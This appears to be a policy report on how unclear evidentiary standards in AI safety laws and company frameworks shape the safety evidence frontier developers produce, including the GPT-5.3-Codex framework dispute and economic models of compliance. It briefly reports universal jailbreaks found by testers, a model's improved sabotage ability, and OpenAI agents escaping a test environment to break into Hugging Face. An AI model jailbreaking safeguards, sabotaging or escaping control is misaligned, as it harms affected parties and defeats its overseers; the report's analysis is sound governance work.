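# How unclear evidence standards shape the safety evidence AI developers produce

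## Safety cases and the rules that ask for safety evidence

An evidentiary standard for AI safety is a rule, written or unwritten, for what evidence a developer must show, and how strong it must be, before someone accepts the claim that a model is safe enough. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish such evidence when they release a model, partly under their own policies and partly under laws that three US states and the European Union have adopted. These policies and laws seldom specify how much evidence is enough. Evidentiary ambiguity is doubt about that threshold, as distinct from doubt about whether the model is dangerous or whether anyone will enforce the rule.

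A developer about to release a model may worry that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff could spend a week running automated tests that score the model on thousands of biology questions. Or they could recruit volunteers with basic laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and measure over several months how far each group gets with harmless stand-in tasks. The staff would learn far more from the trial about what people can do with the model's help, but it would cost more and delay the release, and it might show that the model does help. The developer has to choose before it knows which kind of evidence an outside assessor will want, or whether the assessor would accept either.

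### What a safety case contains

A safety case is the most demanding form in which a developer can present its evidence. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the developer has to establish, the argument explains why the claim holds, the evidence supports each step of the argument, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue that it is safe enough.

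In their worked sketch, the scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use, with an AI assistant watching for misuse and alerting staff. The objective is a yearly chance below one in ten million that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the developer breaks this claim down into red lines that the model does not cross. The evidence consists of test results, a report from outside experts who attacked the model, an account of how specialists chose the red lines, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. If the model improves more than the developer allowed for, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

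No test on that list measures a one-in-ten-million chance. The safety case has to argue from test scores to a level of risk, and whoever reviews it must judge whether that argument is sound. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case like it would be sufficient.

Safety cases came out of industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where firms used to show safety by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave firms little reason to think about the safety of the whole system. Safety cases gave them that reason, but some ambiguity is built into the method, because a firm without a checklist of what to submit has to work out for itself what will persuade. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners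 think they do. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are so hard to write and to review.

Frontier developers' safety cases have not reached the standard of those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those industries would be difficult because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

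### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Developers already have safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do at given results. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Following a framework is not enough to make a safety case because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, the developer would also have to explain why a model that stays within the framework poses an acceptable risk.

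Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, one threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, the first time the company had placed a model at that level. OpenAI had earlier thought only that Astra might reach Critical, but changed its view after gathering more evidence and running further tests. It concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected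 systems without a person guiding each step.

Testers who gave Astra a single attempt and no tools might well have placed it lower. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, time and extra training. Without it, a low score is little evidence that the model lacks an ability. Seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment on elicitation.

Outsiders learn the results mainly from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. They may also hear from an assessor, which is any outside body that tests a model, reviews a safety case or audits a developer's compliance, for example with the developer's own framework. METR acts as an assessor when it tests a company's model.

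### The kinds of evidence

Developers draw on six main kinds of evidence.

- Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program marks. LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, is one. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on benchmark numbers more heavily than most other developers.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help. A virologist might spend days asking it to solve the problems that stop amateurs.
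- Uplift trials compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model.
- In tests of safeguards, staff or contractors try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring around a model. The results bear on the protection and leave open what the model could do without it.
- Staff judgement is the view of people inside the company who have used the model or weighed the other results. It often decides the matter when the test scores are mixed.
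- In outside review, an assessor runs its own tests or goes through the developer's evidence.

A developer rarely relies on one kind of evidence alone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a longer list, which adds outside research, literature reviews, market analyses, experience with earlier models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. With so many options, the choice of which evidence to produce matters a good deal.

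The developer makes this choice more than once. OpenAI's November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal use and public release, with different protections at each stage. Evidence that would be enough for a model in a sealed research environment may fall well short for one that millions of people can use.

### Who asks for the evidence

The oldest requirements for safety evidence are those that AI companies set for themselves in their safety frameworks. All twelve frameworks that METR studied provide for later updates, so a company can rewrite the standard it has to meet.

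California gave these promises legal force with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Large frontier developers must now write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers set these thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. According to the paper, the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The quality of what developers submit therefore matters for that policy as well as for compliance.

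SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places more duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

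New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same pattern with some different numbers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, adds a requirement that the model's computing costs exceed $100 million, and sets the casualty threshold at 100. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

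Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require independent audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, covers much the same developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or undergo a yearly audit until 2028. The developer hires the auditor, who must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial run before the audits become mandatory. Nobody will have seen what an auditor accepts under this law until the first reports appear.

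The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which EU law classes as having "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. Companies now write with several of these texts in mind. For example, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match both SB 53 and the Code, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

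The United States has no comparable federal statute. The leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that rise with a company's size. All developers above the 10²⁶ line would publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a framework and a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses. The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The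 bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of this kind, and its stated targets are the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and its terms may change. As of September, LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, had been pressing for a committee session that month to amend the bill and vote on it. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

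In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Officials later shared the program's outline with a handful of companies but had not published the details by September, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

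### The developer's choice

A developer choosing between a week of benchmarks and a months-long trial is weighing how much money and delay each involves, how likely each is to produce an unwelcome result, how well each distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, and how likely each is to be accepted as evidence.

A test's power depends on how much more often safe models pass it than dangerous ones do. Suppose that 10 models in every 100 are dangerous (the numbers here are invented). If 90% of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones pass a benchmark, that makes 81 safe models and 5 dangerous ones, so about 6% of the models that pass are dangerous. If the same share of safe models but only a tenth of the dangerous ones pass a trial, that makes 81 and 1, or about 1% dangerous. Real tests do miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes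 limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access and built new tests.

Whether safety evidence is accepted depends on who reviews it, and even a company's own reviewers can want more than they first receive. Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI board committee that can hold back a release. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his court testimony in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026). Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and on many other occasions had "asked for more data prior to final review". Staff may have misjudged what the committee required, or the requests for data may have been routine follow-up questions.

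In the simplest case, a developer cares only about getting its model accepted and compares *aV* − *c* for each kind of evidence, where *a* is the chance of acceptance, *V* is what acceptance is worth to the company and *c* is the cost of the evidence. This expression leaves out power, which is how well the evidence separates safe models from dangerous ones. Power affects the choice only if assessors reward stronger evidence with a higher *a*, or if the developer has its own reasons to find out whether the model is dangerous, as many developers say they do. When the standard is clear, *a* is close to one for evidence that meets it and close to zero for the rest, provided the results are favourable. If the standard is ambiguous, the developer has to guess *a*. A trial still takes just as long and has the same power, but the developer doesn't know how much running it will improve the chance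 of acceptance.

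## Where the standards for safety evidence are unclear

A developer that cannot tell whether an assessor will accept its evidence may be unsure how much risk is acceptable, what counts as evidence, how strong the evidence must be, or who decides. Clarifying one of these does not clarify the others. For example, a regulator could publish a full list of approved tests without specifying how much risk those tests have to rule out.

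### How much risk is acceptable

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to reduce risk enough that a model's "anticipated benefits" will "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill defines 22 terms, but not "benefits". An assessor would have to decide whether the company's own profits count, whether to include benefits that a rival's model would have brought anyway, and how to weigh money against lives.

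Suppose everyone agrees that a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people (these numbers are invented). That is ten expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $100 million a year, a hundredth of the benefits. Yet the sketch by Buhl and colleagues set its limit at one in ten million for an event with 1,000 or more deaths, and this model exceeds that limit by a factor of 10,000. An assessor who multiplies probability by magnitude would pass the model, but one who gives extra weight to very large disasters might not. The bill's wording allows either approach.

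Company policies have the same gap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. (Google DeepMind has published a safety case that leaves "severe harm" undefined.) But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without specifying a maximum acceptable probability.

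### What counts as evidence and how strong it must be

The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for model evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art". That rules out obviously dated tests, but it doesn't specify whether a developer needs an uplift trial or can rely on a good benchmark. The standard also changes with the practices of other companies and researchers, some of which they don't publish. A trial that was state of the art when a developer planned it may no longer be when the results come in.

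The Code is similarly unspecific about evaluators' access to the model, which it says should be "appropriate". Access affects the strength of the evidence, because evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning, or test a version without its usual refusals, can rule out more possibilities than evaluators with an ordinary user account. A developer that gives evaluators less access can still argue that it was appropriate.

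The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the standard for safety evidence to the assessors. An organisation applying for an IVO licence would submit a plan with the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The government would set minimum requirements for assessments, but licensed IVOs could differ in what else they require. One might require an uplift trial that another considers optional.

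OpenAI's framework is more specific about the kinds of evidence. Every covered model goes through automated tests with pass marks that the company sets in advance. More demanding "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and outside evaluations, follow only if the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, asks for them. The framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the pass marks alone don't determine the outcome.

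OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a coding model in February, shows how much unclear standards leave to a developer's judgement. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that reliably get a model past its safeguards, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. It drew forbidden cybersecurity answers on about 78% of the institute's test prompts when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, reasoning that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that monitoring would catch many people who used them, and that staff could fix the ones that became public. That judgement may be right, but the framework would also allow a reviewer to reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

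### Who decides

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to follow safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The government then enforces the company's own wording. If that wording is ambiguous, the company normally decides what it means before a model is released. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. On safeguards, the group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. A state attorney general can object, but usually only after the model is released.

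A company may also choose which of its documents becomes binding. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, while its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and objects that its risk tiers have no binding safeguards attached. The article's publisher, the Midas Project, is a watchdog group that campaigns on this issue. A company could also have ordinary legal reasons for keeping its enforceable promises short. Either way, an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would be applying a standard that Anthropic chose.

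### Doubt about the model and doubt about enforcement

Evidentiary ambiguity often comes together with scientific uncertainty about the model and with doubt about enforcement, but each can occur alone.

A rule's meaning can be unclear even when nothing else is in doubt. An auditor in Illinois, for example, might learn that a developer ran one of its promised tests three weeks late. Everyone agrees on what happened and what the test found, and the law requires the audit. The auditor still has to decide whether the developer substantially complied.

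The uncertainty over GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity rating was scientific, so better tests would have reduced it but clearer wording of the standard would have done little. The model reached OpenAI's pass marks on three sets of hacking tests, including one in which it completed 80% of the attack scenarios on simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-guarded target. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in the firm's own multi-stage test. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had reached that level.

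The closest example of a clear standard with unclear enforcement comes from xAI. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later, Gallagher recounts, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9% on that measure. Both the limit and the result were plain numbers, but no outside body was responsible for comparing them. The wording was also in dispute, because xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.

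### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating led within days to a dispute over what the rating required. The dispute involved the first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53, which depended on one row of a table.

In OpenAI's framework, the row for High cybersecurity capability has one column describing the risk and another listing the safeguards. For "large-scale internal deployment", the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, which is a model acting against its developer's intentions, and adds no further condition. The risk column, however, describes models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack without a person directing it. If the safeguards column applies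 on its own, OpenAI needed the safeguards before it used GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company. If the risk column limits it, OpenAI needed them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy.

A second table in the framework is also ambiguous. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report when a model is High in any tracked category. The sentence's placement in that row suggests that it applies only to models with long-range autonomy, a reading that favours OpenAI. Taken literally, it would apply to every High model, including earlier ones that OpenAI had rated High only for biology.

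OpenAI released the system card on 5 February 2026. In a note, the company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended High cybersecurity capability to trigger the safeguards only when combined with long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in future versions. It also said it had no evidence that the model had the autonomy needed to escape or to sabotage research.

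That finding rested on limited measurement. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxies, of which it named only TerminalBench, a test of how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. Other parts of the same system card give reason to doubt the finding. The section on simulated attacks describes "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it, though it rarely acted covertly. These results don't show that the model could have carried out a long attack without direction, but they do mean that OpenAI needed evidence to conclude that it lacked long-range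 autonomy.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation five days after the release. The group argued that OpenAI had crossed its own threshold without putting the misalignment safeguards in place, and that the framework had been binding under SB 53 since January. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The spokesperson said that the proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

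The critics disputed both parts of that answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler also found the language clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

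*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, listed what High cybersecurity capability triggers. The list included misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, followed by the word "probably". A careful outsider therefore leaned towards the critics' reading, but not with full confidence. This earlier reading is useful because it came ten months before the dispute, when nobody yet had a stake in the answer.

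The critics' reading fits the text better, because the column that sets out the requirements contains no condition about autonomy. But OpenAI did not invent its reading after the fact, since the words "in conjunction with" had been in the framework since April 2025. The mismatch between the columns could be explained by careless drafting, or by OpenAI resolving an ambiguous sentence in its own favour on the day it wanted to release a model. The public documents do not show which explanation is correct.

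The choice of reading changed what evidence OpenAI had to produce. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model lacked autonomy, because the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company can make about a misaligned model. But it would have had to make that argument in a safeguards report, with evidence of how well its protections worked and an estimate of the remaining risk. On OpenAI's reading, the same claim, supported by proxy tests and expert judgement, made that report unnecessary. The company did monitor its staff's use of the model and took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave. It also conceded that this monitoring, which checked activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

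In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a finding against OpenAI would have mattered mostly as a precedent. As far as the public record shows, the state has never said which reading is correct.

The state did act later, over a different event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use in place. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California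 Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Bonta sued on 16 November. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", so a court may examine some of the company's promises closely. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The break-in involved different models, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it does show that the danger described in the framework's risk column was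 real.

### The case for open wording

Lawmakers have good reason to leave some of this open, because tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, introduced simulated-network attacks in its cybersecurity testing in April 2025, rebuilt its set of hacking challenges in July because some had become trivial, and added new network scenarios in August, November and the following February. A law that named the April tests would have required obsolete evidence by the summer. The FRONTIER Act seems designed to address this. Each IVO would have to explain how its methods will "keep pace" with the technology, and could lose its licence if they became obsolete.

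Legislators also know less than developers about what a given test can show. Gallagher summarizes the policy writer Dean Ball as arguing that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies that have to meet them. A precise rule can also fail if developers build their evidence to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose.

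These arguments are strongest for test methods and the strength of evidence, where knowledge changes from month to month. They are much weaker for the amount of acceptable risk, because a judgement about how much risk the public should have to bear doesn't become outdated when a benchmark does. Fast-moving technology also doesn't explain why nobody outside the company could settle a disputed sentence before a release. OpenAI could have made the sentence disputed in February clear without forecasting future tests. In April 2025, it could have written either that misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy or that they don't, and either version would still have been usable when GPT-5.3-Codex arrived.

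## How much evidence firms produce when the required level is uncertain

A developer that doesn't know how much evidence an assessor will want can produce more than it thinks necessary, to be safe, or decide that trying to satisfy the assessor isn't worth the money. In the 1980s, economists worked out when a firm facing a vague legal rule will do one or the other. Calfee and Craswell set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and also published the argument in journals in 1984 and 1986.

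Calfee and Craswell give the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. The railway saves money by buying fewer spark arresters, but it must pay for the fires if a court finds it careless, and nobody knows in advance how much precaution the court will require. The court might be lenient, in which case some of the money spent on precautions was wasted, and that possibility tempts the railway to do too little. But each extra precaution also makes the railway slightly less likely to be found careless and have to pay for every fire, including those that a careful railway would have caused, which tempts it to do too much. Calfee and Craswell showed that either effect can be stronger, even when the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

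### The model applied to evidence

The version of their model that carries over most easily to safety evidence has a fixed penalty. Let *x* be the amount of evidence a firm produces, measured by its cost. The assessor has a bar in mind, the firm doesn't know where it is, and the firm loses *D* if *x* falls below it. *D* could be a fine, or the value of a launch that the assessor blocks. The firm chooses *x* to minimise

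*x* + *D* · P(bar > *x*)

If *D* is the value of the launch, this is the same as maximising *aV* − *c*, the developer's comparison from the start of the report. The chance of acceptance *a* now rises as the firm adds evidence.

One more unit of evidence costs 1 and lowers the chance of falling short by the probability that the required level lies within that unit, which is the density of the required level at *x*. A firm that produces any evidence therefore stops where this density times *D*, the loss from falling short, equals 1 and the density is falling. Where the density is rising, the next unit reduces the expected loss by more than the last one did, so the firm does better by continuing. The firm produces this amount only if doing so costs less overall than producing nothing and accepting the expected loss.

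When the required level of evidence is uncertain, a firm has to make its own guess about where it lies. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) explains how such guesses arise with an example from tax law, where a company may have to transfer "substantially all" of its assets to avoid a tax. A lawyer might think the threshold is most likely 60%, probably between 50% and 70%, and almost certainly between 40% and 80%. Plotted as probabilities, those beliefs form a bell curve. Staff at an AI company could guess in the same way how many hours of expert red-teaming an assessor will expect.

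Suppose a firm believes that the required level of evidence is normally distributed with a mean of 10, and that it will lose 30 if its evidence falls short (these numbers are invented). The standard deviation measures how unsure the firm is about the required level.

| Standard deviation of the bar | Evidence produced | Chance of falling short | Cost of evidence plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
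| 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 1% | 12.6 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 9% | 19.4 |
| 11 | 0 | 82% | 24.6 |

When the firm is slightly uncertain about the required level, it produces a margin of about two units and is almost sure to pass. With more uncertainty, the required level could plausibly be higher, so the firm increases its output to 16.6 units. Output peaks at about 17.3 units when the standard deviation is a little over 7. Beyond that point, each unit of evidence reduces the risk of failing very little. At a standard deviation of 11, the best positive amount is 14.5 units, at a total cost of 24.74, while producing nothing costs 24.55, so the firm produces nothing. This drop is abrupt, since the firm still produces nearly 15 units at a standard deviation of about 10.8.

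This collapse depends partly on the shape of the curve. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 11 puts 18% of the probability below zero, which amounts to an 18% chance that the assessor will require no evidence. If the firm is sure that the assessor will require some, we remove that part of the curve and scale up the rest to total 100%. The firm then produces about 18.3 units at the same standard deviation and stops producing evidence only when the standard deviation passes 15. Great uncertainty can still stop a firm from producing evidence, but it takes much less uncertainty to do so when the firm sees a real chance that none will be required.

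The switching point also depends on the loss, *D*. With the original curve and a loss of 20, the firm gives up at a standard deviation of about 6. With a loss of 60, it still produces 23.7 units at a standard deviation of 11. If the loss is only slightly larger than the cost of meeting the bar, a little uncertainty is enough to make the firm give up. A firm that stands to lose 12 will produce 10 units when it knows the bar is 10, but nothing when the standard deviation is 1. Calfee and Craswell similarly found that firms tend to take excessive precautions against accidents when the losses at stake are large and too few when they are small. They also found that risk-averse firms are more inclined to take excessive precautions.

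### More evidence with less chance of acceptance

In the example, the firm with a standard deviation of 5 produces a third more evidence than the firm with a standard deviation of 1, but is about seven times as likely to fall short. A large amount of evidence may therefore mean only that the firm was unsure what the assessor wanted.

Raskolnikov proposes judging firms' responses to vague rules by the chance that an authority will find their conduct lawful, which he calls probabilistic compliance. Calfee and Craswell had compared conduct with the socially optimal level, but for many rules nobody knows what that level is. Raskolnikov reran one of their simulations, in which a higher number means more harmful activity and 500 is the social optimum. When the rule was almost certain, the firm chose 497 and was practically sure to be found lawful. When the rule was much less certain, with a standard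 deviation of 400, the firm chose nearly the same level, 500, but had only a 50% chance of being found lawful.

Across forty such simulations, Raskolnikov found that less doubt generally went with a higher chance of success. In nine of them the pattern reversed at some levels of doubt, but only where doubt was so great that even outright evasion had a fair chance of passing or full compliance had a fair chance of failing. He considers a normal curve implausible at those levels, for much the same reason that it misleads at a standard deviation of 11 in the example above.

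He also expects compliance to decline over time, because clients press their lawyers to approve cheaper positions and lawyers come to read a vague standard as more and more forgiving. A regulator can stop this either by clarifying the rule or by reminding everyone that it is still unclear. The argument would apply to AI developers only if their advisers face the same pressure.

### Penalties that grow with the shortfall

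So far, the firm's loss has been the same whether it missed the required level by a little or a lot. But regulators with limited staff tend to pursue the worst cases first. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, model this by setting the chance of enforcement equal to the gap between what the law turns out to require and what the firm did, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

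Suppose a firm's effort is 0.5 and the required level is known to be 0.6. The firm falls short by 0.1, and the chance of enforcement is 10%. If the required level is instead equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, its average is still 0.6, but the average chance of enforcement rises to 15%. At 0.4, the firm faces no enforcement but gains nothing from exceeding the requirement. At 0.8, it falls short by 0.3, and the chance of enforcement is 30%. Baker and Raskolnikov prove that when enforcement targets large shortfalls, more uncertainty about the required level always leaves the firm worse off, provided the average level stays the same. The proof also covers fines that rise with the size of the shortfall.

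With a fixed penalty and no targeting, more uncertainty about how much evidence is required can help a firm. In the worked example, when the standard deviation of the required level rises from 11 to 20, the expected loss of the firm that has given up producing evidence falls from 24.6 to 20.7, because it becomes more likely that no evidence was required.

A firm that is worse off may still produce either more or less evidence. If the required level again has a mean of 10, but the firm loses 1.5 for each unit it falls short, it stops when the chance of falling short is two in three. It therefore produces 9.6 units at a standard deviation of 1 and 7.8 at a standard deviation of 5. If it loses 3 per unit, it produces 10.4 and 12.2. Uncertainty still raises or lowers the amount, depending on the size of the penalty, but the amount no longer drops suddenly to zero.

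Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton as a sign that companies dislike vague rules. Three quarters of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. The result fits their theory, but managers' dislike of risk could also explain it, and respondents didn't have to pay the higher taxes they said they would accept. The survey also measured preferences, so it doesn't show what businesses do when the guidance is unclear.

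### What the experiments found

The most direct test broadly supports the model. Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, ran a laboratory experiment that varied how unpredictable a legal standard was. As Baker and Raskolnikov describe it, participants chose a position on a sliding scale and could see the payoffs attached to each one. Participants were more cautious than necessary only when the standard was slightly unpredictable. As it became more unpredictable, they became less cautious than was efficient. Even minimal uncertainty also made individual choices erratic, which the simple model does not predict. Baker and Raskolnikov point out that the set-up was abstract enough to represent uncertainty about detection or sanctions as easily as uncertainty about the law.

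Tax experiments show that penalties affect how people respond to uncertainty. Beck, Davis and Jung (1991), in *Experimental Evidence on Taxpayer Reporting under Uncertainty*, gave participants a range within which their true taxable income might fall and asked them how much to report. Participants paid tax on what they reported, and an audit brought a penalty if the true figure was higher. In the experiment that induced participants to be risk-neutral, more uncertainty raised reported income when penalties or the chance of an audit were high, and lowered it when they were low. Participants kept aiming at about the same relative point in the range, however wide it was. In the calculation with penalties per unit, the firm likewise keeps its chance of falling short fixed, so its output changes with the spread.

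Alm, Jackson and McKee reported in 1992 that uncertainty about the chance of a tax audit increased compliance when participants believed their evasion would not affect government spending. This uncertainty was about enforcement, so the finding applies only indirectly to unclear evidence standards.

Other results conflict with the idea that a little doubt makes people careful. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, asked 1,620 Americans to move a circle past an on-screen traffic light. The rule was to wait for green, but every second of waiting cost them five pence, and they knew nobody would punish them for going early. When the light turned straight from red to green, 58% waited. When a yellow light came on three seconds before the green, only 39% did. The whole drop came from people who moved on yellow.

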